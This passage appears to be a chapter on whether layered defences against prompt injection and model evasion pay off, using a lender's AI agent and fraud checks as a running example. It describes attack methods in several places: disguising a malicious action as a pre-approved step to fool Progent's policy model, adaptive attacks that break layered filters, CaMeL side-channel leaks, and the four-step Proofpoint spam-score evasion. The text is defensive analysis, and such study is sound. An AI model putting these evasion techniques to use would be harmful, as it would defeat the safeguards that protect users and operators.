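| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

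CaMeL's 0% attack rate here is not evidence of security, since an agent that was switched off would get the same score. DRIFT's result is more informative, because it stopped nearly all the attacks while the agent still finished more than half as many tasks as it did undefended. Classifiers that screen text can also keep an agent from finishing its tasks. With two of the three that Li and colleagues tested, the agent finished 10% of tasks or fewer.

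Meta SecAlign has the best balance of task completion and attack resistance in the table, and Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defence. The ordinary Llama model it came from completed only 10% of tasks, and 11.9% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 9.0% for Meta SecAlign. This small drop probably understates how much the training helped, because an agent that fails at most of its own tasks will often fail at the attacker's too.

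In the test, agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish without asking. An outside defence that relies on confirmation for difficult cases will do badly under that instruction. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models, so the table is better evidence of lost usefulness than of security.

Open-ended requests are also a security problem. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests, 66.7% of attacks on undefended agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when the user left the choice of action most open, compared with 13.9% when the request specified everything. Agents therefore seem to need protection most on the tasks that are hardest to plan in advance.

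Some newer systems try to avoid this loss by judging each call just before it runs, without a fixed plan. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether untrusted data influenced a call and whether the user's request authorises its effects. Agents using it lost at most three points of usefulness across eight benchmarks. A small adaptive search for attacks failed on all 30 of its targets, but by the 3/n rule the true success rate could still be nearly 10%. The researchers also describe a stricter version with a formal guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't fully cover the version they tested, which can restore a call after blocking it.

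Few of these systems have been tested against attackers who know how they work. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent this way, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 24 of AgentDojo's tasks. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then disguised the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already approved, hoping that the model that writes Progent's rules would permit it. This succeeded only 2.6% of the time, perhaps because the milder wording also persuaded the agent less often. Adding Progent to the undefended agent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers describe the result as preliminary. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

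Whether the lost work matters depends on how much a successful attack would cost. If each task would take a member of the lender's staff ten minutes, at $40 an hour, a defence that loses seven tasks in every hundred, as CaMeL did on AgentDojo, adds about 47 cents per task in labour. If one task in 10,000 involves an attack, and 30% of attacks would succeed without the defence, a defence that stops them all saves money when a successful attack costs more than about $15,600. With DRIFT's loss of 23 points, that figure would be about $52,000. A leak of many customers' bank statements could easily cost more than either amount, but a misfiled email would cost less.

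### What a guarantee covers

Write q for the user's request, and u and u′ for any two versions of the outside text. When an agent plans before it reads, its program P satisfies

P(q, u) = P(q, u′).

Outside text cannot change the program, but it can affect which branch runs if the program contains a choice, such as "if the form is missing, send a reminder". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an injection as successful if it makes the agent issue a call outside its plan or corrupts a value that the plan uses. Keeping the program fixed prevents only the unplanned call, so the tags and policies must handle the corrupted value.

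Secrecy needs a stronger condition. Let s₀ and s₁ be two possible values of a secret, such as a customer's income, and let out(s) stand for everything an outsider can observe when the secret is s. An agent keeps the secret if, whatever else is in its context,

d(out(s₀), out(s₁)) ≤ δ,

where d measures how easily someone could tell the two cases apart and δ is close to zero. PACE's designers use a condition of this kind as a yardstick, but don't claim to meet it. Their system looks for protected values in several encodings, and it can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

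CaMeL doesn't fully meet the condition either. If a program sends one reminder for every overdue payment on a customer's file, anyone who can count the reminders learns the number of overdue payments, even if no message mentions it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks through such side channels, one from an indirect dependency like this and one from an error that the attacker provokes.

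Planted text can also cause harm without making the agent call a forbidden tool. If the underwriter asks whether an employer looks genuine, text planted on the employer's website could lead the agent to report in its summary that it does. CaMeL's stated goals exclude this kind of harm. The lender can reduce the damage by treating the summary as the applicant's own claim and checking the employer against a company register.

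In some tasks, outside text has to determine what the agent does. A user may want the agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to a calendar. A policy that stops the email from influencing the calendar also stops the agent from doing this task. CaMeL handles such cases by asking the user, which brings back the weaknesses of human review. If an agent asks for confirmation 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will approve harmless requests for about a year of working days before seeing a malicious one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even a careful user may miss data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't show, and that checking a draft is much harder over a voice interface. Asking rarely should help, as should showing only what the outsider could have changed, for example "Send the income form to this address, which came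 from the applicant's email?"

The tags can also be wrong from the start. Most systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, but users paste in text from elsewhere. Narisetty and colleagues mention a system, FIDES, that treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would lead to more refusals.

Even with correct tags, the protection depends on how good the policies are. CaMeL checks each call separately, so its policies can't easily express a rule about a whole task, such as requiring approval before a computer is cut off from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the entire program against such rules before it runs. They wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. However, they had chosen the rules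 to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

A policy that looks sound can also leave a gap between two tasks. Suppose the lender lets the agent send files only to addresses in the customer records, which the policy treats as trusted, but also lets the agent update those records from applicants' emails. The agent could add an attacker's address to the records in one task, and the policy would treat it as trusted in the next. To close the gap, the lender would have to store the tag with the address, or have someone confirm each new address before the agent can use it.

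## Do several outside defences add up?

To protect its agent, the lender could combine a policy on where files may go, a classifier that scans incoming text and a person who confirms new addresses. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), AI developers are adopting this defence in depth to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails. An extra defence helps to the extent that it stops attacks that get past the others.

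### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. If the checks fail independently, 1% of attacks get through (10% × 10%). But if the second check misses 80% of the attacks that the first one misses, as might happen with a camera and a lidar, 8% get through (10% × 80%).

Some attacks may defeat every check. Suppose that in 5% of attacks the ring pays real people to apply, so the documents, faces and bank accounts are all genuine. Each check still misses 10% of all attacks, including these, and the checks fail independently on the other 95%. For the last column of the table, suppose also that each check flags 1% of honest applicants, independently of the other checks.

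| Number of checks | Attacks that pass all checks, if failures are independent | Attacks that pass all checks, if 5% defeat every check | Honest applicants flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | 4.9% |

With 1,000 attacks a month, 5% of which defeat every check, a third check would stop only two or three more. At $5,000 per attack, that would save about $12,500. The third check would also flag another 970 honest applicants. Reviewing them would cost about $6,500, while refusing them all would cost about $194,000 in lost business.

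### Why layers fail together

Two checks often fail together because they depend on the same thing. If a face match and a liveness check read the same video, a virtual camera can feed the same fake to both. If the lender trains two fraud detectors on its confirmed cases, neither learns from frauds that nobody caught. Two products from different companies may also run on the same engine.

Language models from different companies make surprisingly similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as possible causes. If two checks that each miss a share m of attacks have misses with correlation ρ, the share that passes both is

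m² + ρ m(1 − m).

With m = 10% and the correlations from the forecasting study, between 7.7% and 8.4% of attacks would pass both defences. Forecasting questions aren't attacks, so this only shows how much correlations of that size would matter.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more in their mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture, or are similar in size. But one model from Google and another from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. A lender may therefore gain less from buying the two best filters than from combining one good filter with a different kind of evidence, such as how long the applicant has held a bank account.

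An attacker can also make independent checks fail together by designing one input to pass them all, as Carlini and Wagner did with a classifier and its detector. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that layered filters around a language model stopped every standard attack on one test set but failed 71% of the time against an attacker who targeted the layers.

The lender can measure the overlap by sending known forgeries through every check, even after one check has flagged them. If each check misses 10% of 200 forgeries, about two should get past both checks if the failures are independent, and 16 if 8% of forgeries get past both. The result applies only to forgeries like the ones the lender tested.

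### Two layers around an agent

In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) measured two guards separately and together. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for typical jailbreak wording. AlignmentCheck uses a larger language model to read an agent's reasoning and actions and judge whether they still serve the user's request. The researchers applied both to recordings of ten models doing AgentDojo's tasks.

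| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard 2 alone let through about 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck alone let through about 16%. If their failures were independent, about 7% of these attacks would have passed both guards, giving an overall success rate of 1.2%. The actual rate was about 40% higher, so their failures overlapped, but the two guards together still did better than either alone. The overlap may be modest because PromptGuard 2 checks wording and AlignmentCheck checks behaviour.

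The second guard, AlignmentCheck, was harder to justify on cost. If each lost task again costs $6.67 in labour and one task in 10,000 involves an attack, PromptGuard 2 would pay for itself if a successful attack cost more than about $4,800. Adding AlignmentCheck would pay for itself only above about $50,000, because it prevents fewer additional attacks and interrupts more legitimate work. These figures leave out computing costs, which are also higher for AlignmentCheck.

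The recordings contained only one kind of planted instruction, and the attackers couldn't react to the guards. McKenzie and colleagues' result suggests that an attacker who could react would do considerably better. Chennabasappa and colleagues work for Meta, which developed the guards and uses them in its own products.

### When combining defences creates a weakness

Evtimov and colleagues found that, in deployed systems, the code that joins several checks can undo the protection they provide. They add that when an invalid input gets past the first model, the odd behaviour that follows can help an attacker find an input that works.

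Suppose the lender's document check returns a risk score from 0 to 100, but returns nothing if it can't read the scan. If a programmer has stored missing scores as 0, an unreadable scan counts as the safest possible document. A fraudster could then pass the check by uploading a blurred photograph. The lender should send any application with a missing score to an underwriter.

Averaging scores can cause a similar problem. If the lender refuses applications with an average risk above 50, an application with a forged document scored at 90 can still pass if the face check scores 5, because the average is 47.5. A fraudster who thoroughly fools one check can therefore make up for failing another. Requiring each score to stay below its own limit would prevent this, but would turn away more honest people.

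Evtimov and colleagues also found that connections between components slow repairs. Code that processes a model's output may depend on a particular distribution of scores, and a new version of the model may produce a different one. In some systems, engineers had to keep an old model running beside its replacement until the new one had processed enough data. A lender with five connected checks could therefore take longer to fix a vulnerable check than a lender with two.

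An extra component can also give attackers another way in, as Cylance's whitelist did. Evtimov and colleagues recommend using several models to check one another, but they list as an open research question whether more models increase the attacker's effort.

### What a refusal tells the attacker

A lender that explains a refusal may tell a fraudster which check to work on. Suppose a forged application must pass a document check and an income check, and a fraudster has 100 versions of each part, only one of which works. If the lender says which check failed, the fraudster can work on one part at a time and needs at most 200 applications. If the refusal is the same whichever check failed, the fraudster may have to try all 10,000 combinations. At $200 per application, the maximum cost rises from $40,000 to $2 million.

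The time a refusal takes can also reveal which check refused the application. An instant refusal probably came from the first check, while one that takes ten seconds probably came from a later one. The lender could hide this by running every check and answering after a fixed delay, but it would then pay for checks on applications it had already decided to refuse.

Honest applicants still need to know why the lender refused them. The lender could show a general answer on the website and mail the reasons to the address held by a credit bureau. A fraud ring using stolen identities would usually not receive the letter, and the victim might learn of the theft from it. Someone applying in their own name would still get the reasons.

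### The Proofpoint spam filter

Proofpoint's email filter leaked its spam scores through another system's error messages. The filter wrote the scores into the header, a part of an email that most readers never see. When someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the customer's own mail server could return the message with the scores still attached.

According to MITRE ATLAS, MITRE's public list of attacks, researchers carried out the attack in four steps:

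1. They noticed that the filter left scores in email headers.
2. They sent many emails and collected the scores.
3. They trained a copy of the model and used it to find words that improved or worsened a score. For example, "calculation" helped and "unsub" hurt.
4. They wrote malicious emails that received better scores from the real filter.

NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, likewise says that an attacker could obtain better scores to deliver malicious emails. But a better score didn't necessarily get an email delivered. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says that the copied score was an intermediate value in one spam engine and that the product didn't use it directly to block messages. The vast majority of customers also ran a second engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. The flaw didn't affect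 virus or malware detection, and Proofpoint rated its severity low, at 3.7 out of 10.

This is the vendor's own account, and it omits how many of the crafted emails would have reached an inbox. Customers who relied on the first engine alone had less protection. The account gives a plausible reason why copying one model wouldn't defeat the whole product: the second engine scored each recipient's mail differently, so an attacker couldn't copy it in the same way.

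Proofpoint recommended rejecting mail to nonexistent addresses before it reached the customer's server. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, which the company said would not affect filtering. Neither measure required changing the spam model.

PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of MITRE's records, describes a similar outcome for a phishing detector. Attackers evaded a model that looked for websites imitating well-known brands, but other parts of the system still identified the sites.

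### Where blocked attackers go

Attackers who can't get past a set of defences may try another route or another victim, which criminologists call displacement. For example, after British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, fraud in shops fell, but fraud by telephone and internet, which don't use the chip, increased. Online shopping was growing too, so displacement probably explains only part of the increase. Raff and colleagues expect attackers to choose whatever takes the least effort, but they don't measure how often attackers switch routes or victims.

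Let B be the monthly fraud that a defence initially stops at one firm, and F the defence's monthly cost, including friction. A share u of that fraud returns to the same firm by another route, and a share w moves to other victims. If the displaced fraud does as much damage as before, then

firm's gain = B(1 − u) − F

society's gain = B(1 − u − w) − F.

The second line doesn't count what the fraudsters gain. Suppose the lender's payout rule stops $400,000 of fraud a month and costs $100,000. If 30% of that fraud returns by another route and 50% moves to other lenders, the lender gains $180,000 a month, but society loses $20,000. If only 20% moved to other lenders, society would gain $100,000.

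The incentives also depend on what the fraudsters can earn elsewhere. If the ring makes $300 per application at this lender and could make $250 at a rival, driving it away costs the ring only $50 per application. A similar rule at every lender would hurt the ring much more, because it would have to find another kind of fraud. Lenders can share reports of fraud, and Evtimov and colleagues propose a public database of model failures for a similar purpose. Attackers could also read a public database, so lenders might share the details of a new forgery privately until they have a defence.

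Displacement can also work in other firms' favour. If fraudsters know that some lenders run a certain check but can't tell which ones, they may also avoid lenders that don't run it. A visible check mainly helps the firm that uses it, and it shows fraudsters which lenders to try instead.

### Testing the whole system

A test of one model can't show how much money a decision system will lose. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes consequences for a model, such as corrupted training data, from consequences for the larger system, such as an intruder getting past its protections. For the lender, the most useful measure is the money paid to fraudsters, along with the cost of the defences and the harm to honest applicants.

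Raff and colleagues complain that researchers have no readily available benchmarks for studying attacks and defences across an entire system. AgentDojo and AgentDyn partly fill this gap for software agents. They measure whether an agent carries out the attacker's action and whether it finishes the user's work, rather than just whether a filter labels text correctly. However, they count a misfiled email and a stolen customer file equally, don't measure the attacker's effort, and don't include the staff who might notice a problem later. Chennabasappa and colleagues also call for benchmarks with more realistic workflows and tools.

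The lender would therefore need its own test. It could give an outside team $20,000, six weeks and a full description of the defences, and charge them $200 per application, which is what the ring pays. The team should be able to change its method after each result, because a fixed set of attacks would miss the kind of failure McKenzie and colleagues found. Evtimov and colleagues point out that a system's designers shouldn't be the only people to evaluate its security.

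With this budget, the team can send 100 applications. If eight of them each lead to a $5,000 payout, the team makes a profit of $20,000. If a new check cuts the successful applications from eight to three, the team loses $5,000, and a real ring would probably stop. Cutting them from 20 to 15 would lower the success rate by the same five percentage points but still leave a profit of $55,000.

Three successes in 100 attempts don't prove that the attack is unprofitable, because the true success rate could still be above 8%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the break-even point of 4%, the lender would need about 75 attempts without a success. The team could also repeat its best attacks with one check switched off at a time, to find which checks are preventing losses.

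The lender should test for friction separately, since applicants who give up rarely explain why. It could apply a new check to a random half of applicants for a month and compare how many in each half finish their applications. With about 50,000 people in each half and a usual completion rate of 80%, it could detect a drop of one percentage point. It should also compare groups such as freelancers and recent immigrants, though it may need several months of data for the smaller ones. Until the test ends, fraud that the new check would have stopped can still get through in the other half.
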